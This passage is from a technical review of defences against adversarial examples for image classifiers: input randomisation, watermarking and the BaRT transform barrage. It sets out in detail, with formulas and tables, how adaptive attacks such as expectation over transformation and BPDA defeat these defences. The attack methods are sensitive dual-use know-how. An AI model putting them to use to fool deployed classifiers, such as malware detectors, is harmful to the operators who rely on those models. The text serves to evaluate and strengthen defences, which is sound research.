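# Input randomisation and watermarking as defences against adversarial examples, and what limits them in deployed systems

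## Adversarial examples and defences that act on the input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. In the standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted every pixel in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. People still see the same panda, but the image classifier GoogLeNet, which had labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence, labelled the new version "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. This weakness matters wherever someone benefits from a model's mistake, as the sender of a malicious file does when a malware detector classifies it as harmless.

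*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) divides defences against adversarial examples into three types: retraining the model, altering its internal structure and adding a separate module. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same division. A preprocessing defence is a module that alters or checks each input before the model receives it. It is practical because an operator can add it to a model that somebody else trained. Input randomisation is a preprocessing defence that applies new random noise or a new random transformation to each input to try to disrupt the attacker's change. Input watermarking embeds a hidden signal in trusted inputs so that the operator can later detect tampering.

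### How small changes add up

A classifier computes a score for each possible label of an input and returns the label with the highest score. Most image classifiers convert the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, which people loosely treat as probabilities. The loss measures how wrong the classifier is on an input whose true label is known. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label, so it is near zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident mistake. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input lists, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise the loss.

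A small linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s shows why this works so well. Its input is a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The classifier multiplies each of the 10,000 pixel values by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and outputs "3" if the total, or score, is positive. In this example, every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, and one image of a 3 has a score of +2. The logistic function $1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns a score $s$ of 2 into a probability of 0.88 for "3", and the loss is 0.13.

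The attacker now darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. (This assumes that no pixel is too close to black or white to change by that much.) A change of 0.01 is between two and three of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. Each pixel lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, but 10,000 of them lower it by 5. The score falls to −3 and the probability of "3" falls to 0.05, while the loss rises to 3.05. In general, as Goodfellow and colleagues note, a change of $\varepsilon$ per pixel moves the score by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of pixels. More pixels therefore let the attacker move the score further without making any single change more visible.

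The attack works because the pixel changes are coordinated. If a coin toss decided whether each pixel went up or down by 0.01, the changes would mostly cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.05, a hundredth of what the attacker achieved. This is why ordinary camera noise seldom flips a label. For the same reason, adding small, independent random noise to the attacked image repairs almost nothing in a purely linear model, and the score stays close to −3. A randomised defence has to gain from something else, such as the nonlinearity of a deep network's response or a transformation that moves pixels so they no longer line up with their weights.

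Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier that told real handwritten 3s from 7s, and found that moving each pixel by 0.25 raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. The images have only 784 pixels, so the step had to be larger than it would for images with more pixels. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because designers build them to behave almost linearly so that they are easy to train. Linearity cannot be the whole explanation, though. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports perturbations that fooled a network while pointing partly against the gradient, which a linear model would not allow.

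### Attacks and attackers

Any claim of robustness depends on how much the attacker may change the input. The perturbation budget, usually written $\varepsilon$, is the largest change the defender assumes, measured by a norm. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, the $L_2$ norm is the Euclidean distance between the two images, and the $L_0$ norm is the number of altered pixels. The attack on the linear classifier above has an $L_\infty$ size of 0.01, an $L_2$ size of 1 and an $L_0$ size of 10,000. None of these norms matches human perception well. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that such budgets fit real threats poorly, but defend them as a minimum because a model that fails against an attacker limited in this way will almost certainly fail against a freer one.

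The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the panda paper, spends the whole budget in a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y))$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ its true label and $L$ the loss. For the linear classifier this is exactly the attack worked out above, and no better one exists within the same $L_\infty$ budget. In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient at each one:

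$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t,y))\big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ keeps every pixel within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, and PGD became a standard test.

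Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round. Their attack fixes no budget and searches for the smallest change $\delta$ that produces a chosen wrong label:

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_p + c\cdot f(x+\delta)$$

The function $f$ is positive until the classifier gives the chosen label, then zero or less. The constant $c$ sets how much weight the attack gives to success relative to keeping the change small, and the attack finds a good value by repeated trial. For the linear classifier, the attack shifts each pixel by just over 0.004, about one grey step, which lowers the score from +2 to just below zero. Carlini and Wagner used the method against defensive distillation, a training technique that had reportedly cut attackers' success from 95% to 0.5%, and succeeded on every image they tried.

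All these attacks need the gradient, so they suit a white-box attacker, who knows the model's weights. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) separates black-box attackers who see the scores from those who see only the final label, which reveals much less. Both kinds can train a substitute model and attack that, because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another. They can also search for adversarial examples by submitting many trial inputs, which is called a query attack.

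An attacker's knowledge of the defence is separate from their knowledge of the model. An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is fully specified and with knowledge of how it works. Carlini and colleagues hold defences to Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which the defender assumes that the attacker knows the whole method except for a small secret. The secret must be easy to replace if it leaks, and nobody should be able to work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet these conditions, but a single random vector that the system adds to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtraction.

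### Changing the computation

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, set out the reasoning behind input randomisation. An iterated attack fits its perturbation closely to one network's exact computation. If the image is then resized slightly, the changes no longer meet the weights for which the attacker chose them. In the linear example, a pixel darkened to exploit a weight of +0.05 may now meet a weight of −0.05. If that happens to half of the pixels, the attacker's total of 5 shrinks to almost nothing. The resizing is random so that the attacker can't be sure which computation to attack. A fixed resizing would give little protection, because a white-box attacker could include it in the gradient calculation.

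The transformation has to disrupt the perturbation but preserve the picture, so the classifier must already have a degree of invariance, meaning that transforming a clean input leaves the output unchanged. Deep image classifiers have this for small shifts and changes of scale. The attacker can then look for a perturbation that survives the transformation as well as the picture does, for instance by averaging gradients over many random draws, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT). The attack's success depends on whether one small perturbation can work across most of the draws.

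Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, tested three randomised preprocessing defences on three image collections. Randomness helped against black-box attackers and against attackers who knew the model but not the whole defence, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. White-box attackers who adapted to the defence beat all three, but more randomness forced them to use more computation or larger perturbations. Sharad and colleagues suggest that this could still protect a system whose attackers must work in real time. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, argue that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not increase robustness. Both views can hold, because delay protects a system only if the attacker cannot prepare the input in advance, and an attacker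 who has a copy of the model and can choose any image usually can.

### Checking for tampering

Earlier detectors looked for a statistical trait that adversarial inputs share, and attackers learned to produce inputs without it. Sun and Yang (2021), in *A Watermarking-Based Framework for Protecting Deep Image Classifiers Against Adversarial Attacks*, concluded that there may be no such common trait. In their alternative, the operator uses a secret key to hide a pattern of bits in a trusted image before any attack. When an image arrives for classification, a detector with the same key reads the bits, passes the image to the classifier if they are nearly intact and rejects it otherwise. This method doesn't require knowing what adversarial inputs look like, because the detector checks the image against a pattern that the operator put there.

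An ordinary cryptographic checksum would also reveal tampering, but it no longer matches if even a single bit changes, and images are often compressed before they reach a classifier. Sun and Yang therefore draw on the semi-fragile watermark, which should survive permitted processing such as mild compression but break under other changes.

Watermarking requires a trusted party to mark the image before an attacker can alter it, which is plausible for a factory camera but much less so for a photograph that a stranger uploads. The check also measures damage to the mark, which is only a proxy for danger to the model. It therefore accepts an attack that changes the model's predicted label but leaves the mark readable, and it rejects an honest user's image if software has edited it in a way the designer did not foresee.

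An input watermark is used to show that an image has not changed since a trusted party marked it, but "watermark" has two other common uses in machine learning. One is a mark of ownership on the model itself. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, train a network to give unusual, prearranged answers to a secret set of inputs, so that the owner can test a suspected copy on that set. Some ownership schemes use adversarial examples as the secret set, as *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) describes, but their purpose is to identify stolen models, not to protect inputs. The other use is a label on AI-generated content. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes Google's system, which hides a signal in generated images so that a detector can later identify their origin. Li (2021) also puts a watermark into the network, but as a defence: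 the watermark is a secret that attackers lack, and the scheme uses it to hinder their attacks without checking inputs for tampering.

### How researchers judge a defence

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may use the whole perturbation budget. Researchers usually cannot compute it exactly, because that would mean finding the worst possible change to every input. They run attacks instead, which give only an upper bound. A weak attack makes the defence look more robust than it is. The main exceptions are defences with a mathematical guarantee, such as a certified radius, which is a distance around an input within which no perturbation can change the model's answer.

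Defences have often looked stronger in published tests than they were. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they made the gradient useless for the attacker's search without moving adversarial examples any further from the original inputs. The team broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Randomised defences are prone to this failure because the gradient for one random draw is a poor guide to the next. One of the seven switched off random neurons inside the network, and its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. When Athalye and colleagues attacked it with gradients averaged over ten draws at every step, the network's accuracy fell to zero.

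Researchers then began to run adaptive attacks on their own defences, but these tests were often inadequate. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used known techniques to circumvent all thirteen of the newer defences they examined, nearly all of which had been tested this way. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs an attack fitted to it.

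Standard test suites remain useful for comparing defences. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, as a popular benchmark. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) shows that such a suite can mislead when a defence gives the network spare "dummy" labels that do the user no harm. A standard attack counts pushing the input into a dummy label as a success and stops there, so the test never includes the changes that would do real damage. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) finds that tests of language model defences also rely on fixed attacks, and judges the practice worse there than it was in image research a decade earlier.

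Robust accuracy also means little without clean accuracy, the accuracy on inputs that nobody has attacked. A classifier that labels every input "cat" is perfectly stable under attack but useless. Smaller losses of clean accuracy matter too, because most systems receive far more benign inputs than attacks. If one input in 10,000 is an attack and a defence lowers clean accuracy by two percentage points, the system makes about 200 extra mistakes for each attack the defence might stop. Carlini and colleagues note that any loss of clean accuracy may be too much where attacks are rare and their consequences mild. For a defence that rejects inputs, such as a watermark check, they say the benign inputs it rejects should be counted as well.

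## Random resizing and padding of images

Xie and colleagues put two random steps in front of an ordinary image classifier. Their networks take images of 299 by 299 pixels. The first step resizes the image to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels on each side. The second places the result at a random position in a square of 331 by 331 pixels and fills the rest with zeros. An image of $r$ pixels fits in $331-r+1$ positions across and as many down, so an image left at 299 pixels has 33 × 33 = 1,089 possible positions and one enlarged to 330 has only four. The total over all sizes is

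$$\sum_{r=299}^{330}(331-r+1)^2 = 12{,}528$$

The defence needs no retraining. Convolutional networks can take the slightly larger image because they apply the same small filters at every position, and they are already invariant enough to the small changes in size and position that the defence introduces.

### Results against three attackers

Xie and colleagues tested the defence on 5,000 photographs that all four of their networks classified correctly. The photographs came from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Three of the networks (Inception-v3, ResNet-v2-101 and Inception-ResNet-v2) had ordinary training. The fourth was a version of Inception-ResNet-v2 with adversarial training, meaning that its training data included adversarial examples.

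All the attackers knew the network's weights, but they treated the defence differently. One ignored it and attacked the bare network. Another assumed a single fixed pattern, with the image at its original size in the centre of the frame. The strongest attacked 21 fixed patterns at once, made from five sizes with up to five positions each. This attack was so slow that Xie and colleagues ran it on only 500 images. The table gives the remaining accuracy under three attack methods. One of them, DeepFool, repeatedly treats the classifier as linear to find the smallest change that flips the label.

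| Network and attack | No defence | Attacker ignores defence | One fixed pattern | 21 fixed patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, Carlini-Wagner | 0% | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |
| Inception-v3, DeepFool | 0% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Inception-v3, FGSM (10/255) | 33.0% | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| Adversarially trained, Carlini-Wagner | 0.9% | 98.8% | 99.1% | 86.1% |
| Adversarially trained, DeepFool | 0.2% | 99.1% | 99.2% | 93.5% |
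| Adversarially trained, FGSM (10/255) | 90.2% | 94.3% | 95.2% | 87.9% |

On clean images, accuracy fell from 100% to 97.3% for Inception-v3 and to between 98.3% and 99.3% for the other networks. Accuracy started at 100% because the test left out images the networks got wrong. Inception-v3 gets about 78% of ImageNet images right, and resizing might have corrected some of the rest, so the drop of 2.7 points may overstate the net loss in ordinary use.

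The rise from 0% to 96.9% owes much to the kind of attack. The Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool both minimise the change to the image, so they tend to leave it barely on the wrong side of the decision boundary, where a slight disturbance can bring it back. FGSM, a cruder method, uses the full change it is allowed. It is less effective than the other two against the undefended Inception-v3 but far more effective once random resizing and padding are added.

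A smaller experiment shows that some of these perturbations often failed at image positions they had not been fitted to. Xie and colleagues enlarged the images to 330 pixels, which left only four possible positions in the frame, then fitted the attack to three positions and tested it on the fourth. Inception-v3 still classified 70.2% of the Carlini-Wagner images correctly, but only 38.8% of the FGSM images. A one-pixel shift would have little effect on an attack designed to allow for it.

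Other random changes protected much less. When Xie and colleagues randomly varied the brightness instead, Inception-v3's accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack was only 34.5%. Training had included random brightness changes, which made the network invariant to them. This fits a general trade-off between invariance and protection that later work proved in a simplified setting.

### The 2017 contest

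Independent teams soon tested the defence in a contest that Google Brain organised for NIPS 2017, a leading machine-learning conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes how the organisers ran the submitted attacks against the submitted defences. Xie's team entered the adversarially trained network with a narrower range of sizes, from 310 to 330 pixels, mirrored the image half the time, and averaged the predictions over 30 random patterns. The entry classified 92.4% of the adversarial images correctly and came second among 107 defences. The same network without these additions scored 77.3% and came 56th.

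The 15-point gap is evidence that randomisation helps against an attacker who doesn't expect it. It is weaker evidence about the random steps themselves, because the entry also gained from averaging. In addition, the bare network was public, and *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), which introduced it, reports that some teams attacked it directly. Those teams did not know about the random steps in front of Xie's copy, and the rules did not let them query it. The entry was slower, taking a median of 126 seconds per 100 images against 17 for the bare network, which would matter to a service with real-time deadlines.

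Accuracy also varied widely between attacks, which the average score does not show. A real attacker can choose the method that works best, so worst-case accuracy is more useful than the average. Xie's entry classified only 25.2% of the images correctly against its most damaging attack, and the overall winner only 11.8% against its own. The highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, came from an entry ranked 24th, which also perturbed images at random before passing them to the same public network.

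One competitor, Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, had already found the right way to attack random transformations, which is to average the gradients from several randomly distorted copies of each image. Huang did this to make the perturbations transfer to unknown classifiers. Huang used it only for attacks that could produce any wrong label, because it made attacks that had to produce a particular label less successful.

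### Averaging over the random patterns

Xie and colleagues recognised that the strongest attacker would consider all 12,528 patterns, but they called this "computationally impossible". They argued that fooling the classifier under so many patterns at once would take extremely long and might never converge. Taken literally, "impossible" is too strong. An attack of 200 steps that computed the gradient for every pattern at every step would need about 2.5 million gradients per image. At 100 gradients a second, that would take about seven hours, which is slow but feasible for someone preparing one valuable image. More importantly, the attacker does not need to compute all of these gradients.

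EOT avoids this, and it was already public when the defence appeared. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) developed it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* to make adversarial objects that keep fooling a classifier as the camera angle, distance and lighting change. The same reasoning applies when the defender varies the image on purpose.

Let $t$ be one pattern of resizing and padding, and let $T$ be the distribution from which the defence draws it. The classifier $f$ receives $t(x')$ instead of the attacker's image $x'$. If the attacker knew $t$, they could raise the loss $L(f(t(x')),y)$ by following its gradient as usual. Since they know only $T$, they raise the average loss over all the patterns:

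$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(f(t(x')),y)\big]$$

This average is a weighted sum with one term per pattern. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the attacker can exchange the two operations:

$$\nabla_{x'}\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(f(t(x')),y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_{x'}L(f(t(x')),y)\big]$$

Each gradient on the right is easy to compute. Resizing and padding make every output pixel a fixed weighted sum of input pixels, so for each pattern there is a matrix $A_t$ with $t(x')=A_tx'$. The chain rule then gives

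$$\nabla_{x'}L(f(t(x')),y)=A_t^{\top}\,\nabla_zL(f(z),y)\Big|_{z=A_tx'}$$

The attacker computes the gradient on the transformed image and carries each value back to the original pixels that contributed to it. This accounts for the pixel movement the defence relied on, one pattern of resizing and padding at a time.

The last step replaces the exact average with a sample. At each step of PGD, the attacker draws $m$ new patterns and averages their gradients:

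$$x_{i+1}=\Pi\Big(x_i+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_{x_i}L(f(t_j(x_i)),y)\Big)\Big)$$

A sample of the patterns is enough for the same reason that an opinion poll can describe a large country. If the gradient at one pixel has a standard deviation of $s$ across the patterns, the average of $m$ independent draws has a typical error of $s/\sqrt{m}$, which doesn't depend on the total number of patterns. Suppose the gradient at some pixel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 5, and is roughly normally distributed. A single draw has the correct sign about 66% of the time, while an average of 30 draws has it about 99% of the time. PGD uses only the sign, so averaging 30 draws is nearly as good as averaging all 12,528 patterns.

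The attacker also has to draw new patterns at every step. Xie's strongest attacker used the same 21 patterns throughout, and the Carlini-Wagner attack overfitted to them. Inception-v3 classified only 0.6% of the adversarial images correctly under those patterns, but 62.9% when the defence drew its own. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner identified this overfitting as the flaw in the original test.

EOT can find a perturbation only if a suitable one exists within the budget, and no calculation guarantees that one does. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. Even so, when they put adversarial versions of 1,000 ImageNet images through 1,000 random combinations each of rotation, rescaling, shifting, noise and brightness changes, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time on average. They also printed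 a plastic turtle with an adversarial surface pattern, which the classifier labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs taken from varied viewpoints. These transformations are much more varied than those of the resizing and padding defence, which enlarges an image by a tenth and moves it a few pixels.

### How the defence broke

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used EOT to attack Xie's defence on Inception-v3, with 1,000 random ImageNet images and a budget of 0.031 (8/255). They attempted a harder attack than Xie and colleagues had, making the network assign each image a specific wrong label chosen at random. They succeeded on every image, and accuracy fell to 0.0%. The lowest accuracy Xie and colleagues had reported for this network was 32.8%, under FGSM with a slightly larger budget.

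A randomised classifier may give the same image a different label on the next draw, so a successful attack needs a careful definition. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reported the same result when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. An image that fools the classifier on 90% of draws passes that test only about a third of the time, so luck is very unlikely to explain a perfect score over 1,000 images. *Stochastic Security* (2020) recommends a related precaution: averaging the defended classifier's output over enough draws to approximate its expected value before declaring an attack successful. It gives 10 to 30 as the usual number of draws in attacks.

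The result covers Inception-v3 with ordinary training and includes no figure for the adversarially trained network that Xie's team entered in the contest. That network might keep whatever robustness its training gave it, but the random steps by themselves offered no protection against a white-box attacker who averaged over them.

Attackers have since adopted the same transformation. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018), a later paper by Xie and others, adds random resizing and padding to an iterative attack. At each step, the attack transforms the image with some probability before computing the gradient on a substitute model. This keeps the perturbation from overfitting to the substitute, so it more often fools other models that the attacker cannot inspect. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) describes such transformations as a highly successful family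 of methods, but finds that they can weaken the attack when the substitute has been made robust, and that resizing causes most of the damage.

### Attacking without the averaging

For several years, researchers took the break as proof that a randomised defence forces the attacker to use EOT. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) tested that assumption in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* by rerunning five published attacks without EOT. They used the original code with one random draw per step, and changed only settings such as the number of steps and the step size. To compare how much computation the attacks needed, they counted gradient computations (steps multiplied by draws per step).

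| Defence | Gradients with EOT | Success with EOT | Gradients without EOT | Success without EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Random switching-off of neurons | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Discontinuous activation function | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Detection by added noise | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

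Xie's defence fell to 200 ordinary steps, where the original attack had used 1,000 steps with 30 draws each. That doesn't mean EOT needs 150 times as much computation, because Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had set out to break the defence and not to find the cheapest way of doing so. Nor did EOT bring nothing in every case: on three of the five defences the simpler attack did slightly worse, although Gao and colleagues did not tune it fully. The result does remove the idea that the random steps at least made the attack expensive. (The appendix to the paper gives the range of sizes as 200 to 330 pixels instead of 299 to 330. A wider range should, if anything, have made the attack harder.)

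Gao and colleagues compared the two methods in a simpler test, allowing each 50 gradient computations per image. They rotated each of 1,000 ImageNet images by a random angle between −90 and 90 degrees before classification. An attack using ten steps with five random rotations per step fooled the classifier on 100% of the images, as did one using 50 steps with one rotation per step. When the attack had to produce a chosen label, both versions succeeded on 99.0% of the images.

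The simpler attack can work because repeated steps do some averaging of their own. Consider plain gradient steps of size $\alpha$, with a new pattern $t_i$ at each step and $g(t_i,x_i)$ for the gradient. After $m$ steps the attacker has reached

$$x_m=x_0+\alpha\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}g(t_i,x_i)\approx x_0+m\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}g(t_i,x_0)$$

The approximation holds if the steps are small enough that the image and the gradient barely change along the way. The right-hand side is a single EOT step with $m$ draws and a step size of $m\alpha$. Signed steps behave in much the same way. In the earlier example, one draw gives the correct sign at the pixel 66% of the time, so about 66 of every 100 small steps move the pixel in the right direction and 34 move it in the wrong one, for a net movement of 32 steps in the right direction. Gao and colleagues call this an implicit expectation across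 iterations. It explains their finding that attacks without EOT do best with small steps, while EOT's steadier gradients allow larger ones.

This explanation best fits the three attacks in the table for which Gao and colleagues reduced the step size. For Xie's defence, they kept the original step of 0.1, which is more than three times the budget. If the attack followed the standard signed formula, each step would have pushed every pixel to one edge of its permitted range and erased most of the information from earlier steps. The attack's success suggests a simpler explanation, that the gradients for different patterns are so similar that the gradient from one random draw is usually good enough. FGSM's results in the original experiments also suggest this, since a single full-budget step computed without knowledge of the defence had cut Inception-v3's accuracy to 52.4%.

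The count of 12,528 patterns was therefore a poor measure of how much randomness the attacker faced. That depends on how much the gradients differ between draws, and thousands of slightly shifted copies of a picture may produce very similar gradients. EOT began to help when Gao and colleagues added heavy Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of half the full brightness range. With 1,000 gradients per image and a chosen target label, the attack succeeded on 40.3% of images when it took 100 steps and averaged gradients over ten draws at each step, compared with 34.8% when it took 1,000 steps with one draw each.

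Stronger randomness makes both the attack and the defender's own classification harder. Tramèr and colleagues concluded from the defences they broke that randomness rarely helps unless the design has a principled reason for it. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, report no evidence that random preprocessing works against white-box attackers, except where randomised smoothing uses it to certify a decision.

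## Many random transformations at once

Random resizing and padding failed partly because the random draws were much alike. *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) introduced BaRT, which makes the draws very different by combining 25 image transformations. NVIDIA's account of the project, *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, reports that the team could defeat each transformation on its own with 100% reliability.

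The transformations come in ten groups, including noise, zooming, colour changes, conversion to grey and denoising. For each incoming image, BaRT picks $k$ transformations at random, gives each random settings and applies them in a random order. One draw might blur the image, round its colours to 40 levels and then swirl it around a random point. The order matters because blurring smooths away only the noise added before it.

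*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that choosing $k$ of $n$ transformations in order gives $n!/(n-k)!$ possible sequences. For five out of 25, that is up to 6,375,600, before counting the random settings. However, as with the 12,528 resizing patterns, this number is a poor guide to how hard the attack is.

Raff's team trained a standard network, ResNet-50, to classify transformed ImageNet photographs. They attacked it with PGD, averaging gradients over up to 40 draws of the random transformations. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly. "Top-5" counts an image as correct if its true label is among the network's five highest-scoring labels.

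| Network | Clean, top-1 | Clean, top-5 | Attacked, top-1 | Attacked, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 78 | 94 | 0.7 | 4.4 |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 78 | 94 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 76 | 93 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, $k=5$ | 65 | 85 | 16 | 51 |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, $k=10$ | 65 | 85 | 36 | 57 |

The paper reports a 24-fold improvement on earlier work by comparing BaRT's 36% accuracy under attack with the adversarially trained network's 1.5%. That network had almost no robustness, so the ratio makes the result look better than it is. BaRT also lowered clean accuracy by 11 points. Still, 36% under a white-box attack was unusually high for ImageNet, and attacks that had to produce a chosen wrong label never succeeded against ten transformations.

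NVIDIA presents the amount of computation attackers need as another advantage. Applying several transformations took a few hundred milliseconds per image, while running all the attacks took almost a year of computing time on one of the company's DGX servers. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that the team did not test black-box attackers.

The team argued that no single small perturbation could remain effective under so many different transformations. Their measurements seemed to support this, because with ten transformations the gradients at successive attack steps pointed in almost unrelated directions. But poor gradient estimates would produce the same pattern.

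### Better gradients

Some of BaRT's transformations have no useful gradient. For example, when colours are rounded to a few levels, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), running the real transformation to compute the network's output but using the gradient of a smooth imitation when working back to the pixels. Raff's team trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation.

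Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, tested how good those imitations were. The original code was not public, so they rebuilt BaRT with its designers' help. They used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The same 40-step attack gave very different results depending on where its gradients came from.

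| Source of the gradients | Accuracy, 26 transformations | Accuracy, 21 differentiable ones only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Mostly imitation networks | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Treating every transformation as if it changed nothing | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact gradients wherever they exist | 25.2% | 26.1% |

The trained imitations did worse than the crudest substitute. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons. Each output pixel of an imitation network depended only on input pixels up to ten places away, so the network could not reproduce a crop that moves pixels much further across a 224-pixel image. The imitations had also trained on original images, whereas during an attack most of them received images that other transformations had already changed. Finally, the gradient passes back through the whole sequence, so one bad imitation can make the final gradient inaccurate.

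Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the strongest defence of this kind. They assembled 33 transformations, replaced those without gradients with smooth versions, and used an automated search to tune how often and how strongly to apply each. Their defence averages the network's class probabilities over several transformed copies of the image. Against an ordinary EOT attack it kept 70.8% accuracy on Imagenette, but their own attack reduced this to 6.3%.

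The new attack is mainly a way to get steadier gradients. Where EOT averages the losses from different draws, Sitawarin and colleagues average the network's raw scores, and then compare the best wrong label with the true label $y$:

$$L=\max_{j\ne y}\bar f_j-\bar f_y,\qquad \bar f=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}f(t_i(x'))$$

This loss is positive when a wrong label is ahead. The attack also gives more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections, which vary less between draws. It uses momentum too, so each step includes a decaying sum of earlier ones. Momentum alone reduced accuracy to 23%, and the other two changes without momentum reduced it to 51%. The attack's progress levelled off only after more than a thousand steps.

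AutoAttack, the standard test suite, left accuracy at 85.5% even with EOT added. It usually stops attacking an image after the first misclassification, which may be due to chance when the defence is randomised. Anyone relying on the suite would have thought the defence nearly unbreakable.

The 6.3% figure is for the tuned defence, not BaRT itself. For the rebuilt BaRT, 25.2% is an upper bound, because Sitawarin and colleagues report only the simpler attack against it. In late 2022, *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* still described BaRT as one of the few defences that had withstood tailored attacks. The tuned defence held up better on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes, where it kept 29.9% accuracy under a budget of 8/255. Mądry's adversarial training kept 45.3% on CIFAR-10 at about the same clean accuracy, and 37.1% on Imagenette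 with 11 points less clean accuracy. Adding adversarial training to the tuned defence raised its accuracy under attack to 41.3% on CIFAR-10 and 8.7% on Imagenette.

Adding transformations doesn't reliably help either. *Build a Computationally Efficient Strong Defense Against Adversarial Example Attacks* (Liu, DiValentin and colleagues, 2024) tested combinations drawn from 33 transformations and found many short combinations that did better than longer ones. They measured detection, flagging an image as adversarial if the transformations substantially changed the classifier's output. Under a PGD attack on Inception-v3, 9% of the combinations detected none of the attacks and 32% detected fewer than half. They recommend three strong transformations instead of five random ones, but they chose the three by testing against FGSM and Carlini-Wagner attacks, which is weaker evidence than testing against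 an attack built for the combination.

### Robustness that comes from errors

The break of BaRT left open whether a still more varied defence might work. Gao and colleagues looked for a reason why it should not. Suppose a classifier $F$ is perfectly invariant to the defence's transformations, so that

$$F(t_\theta(x))=F(x)$$

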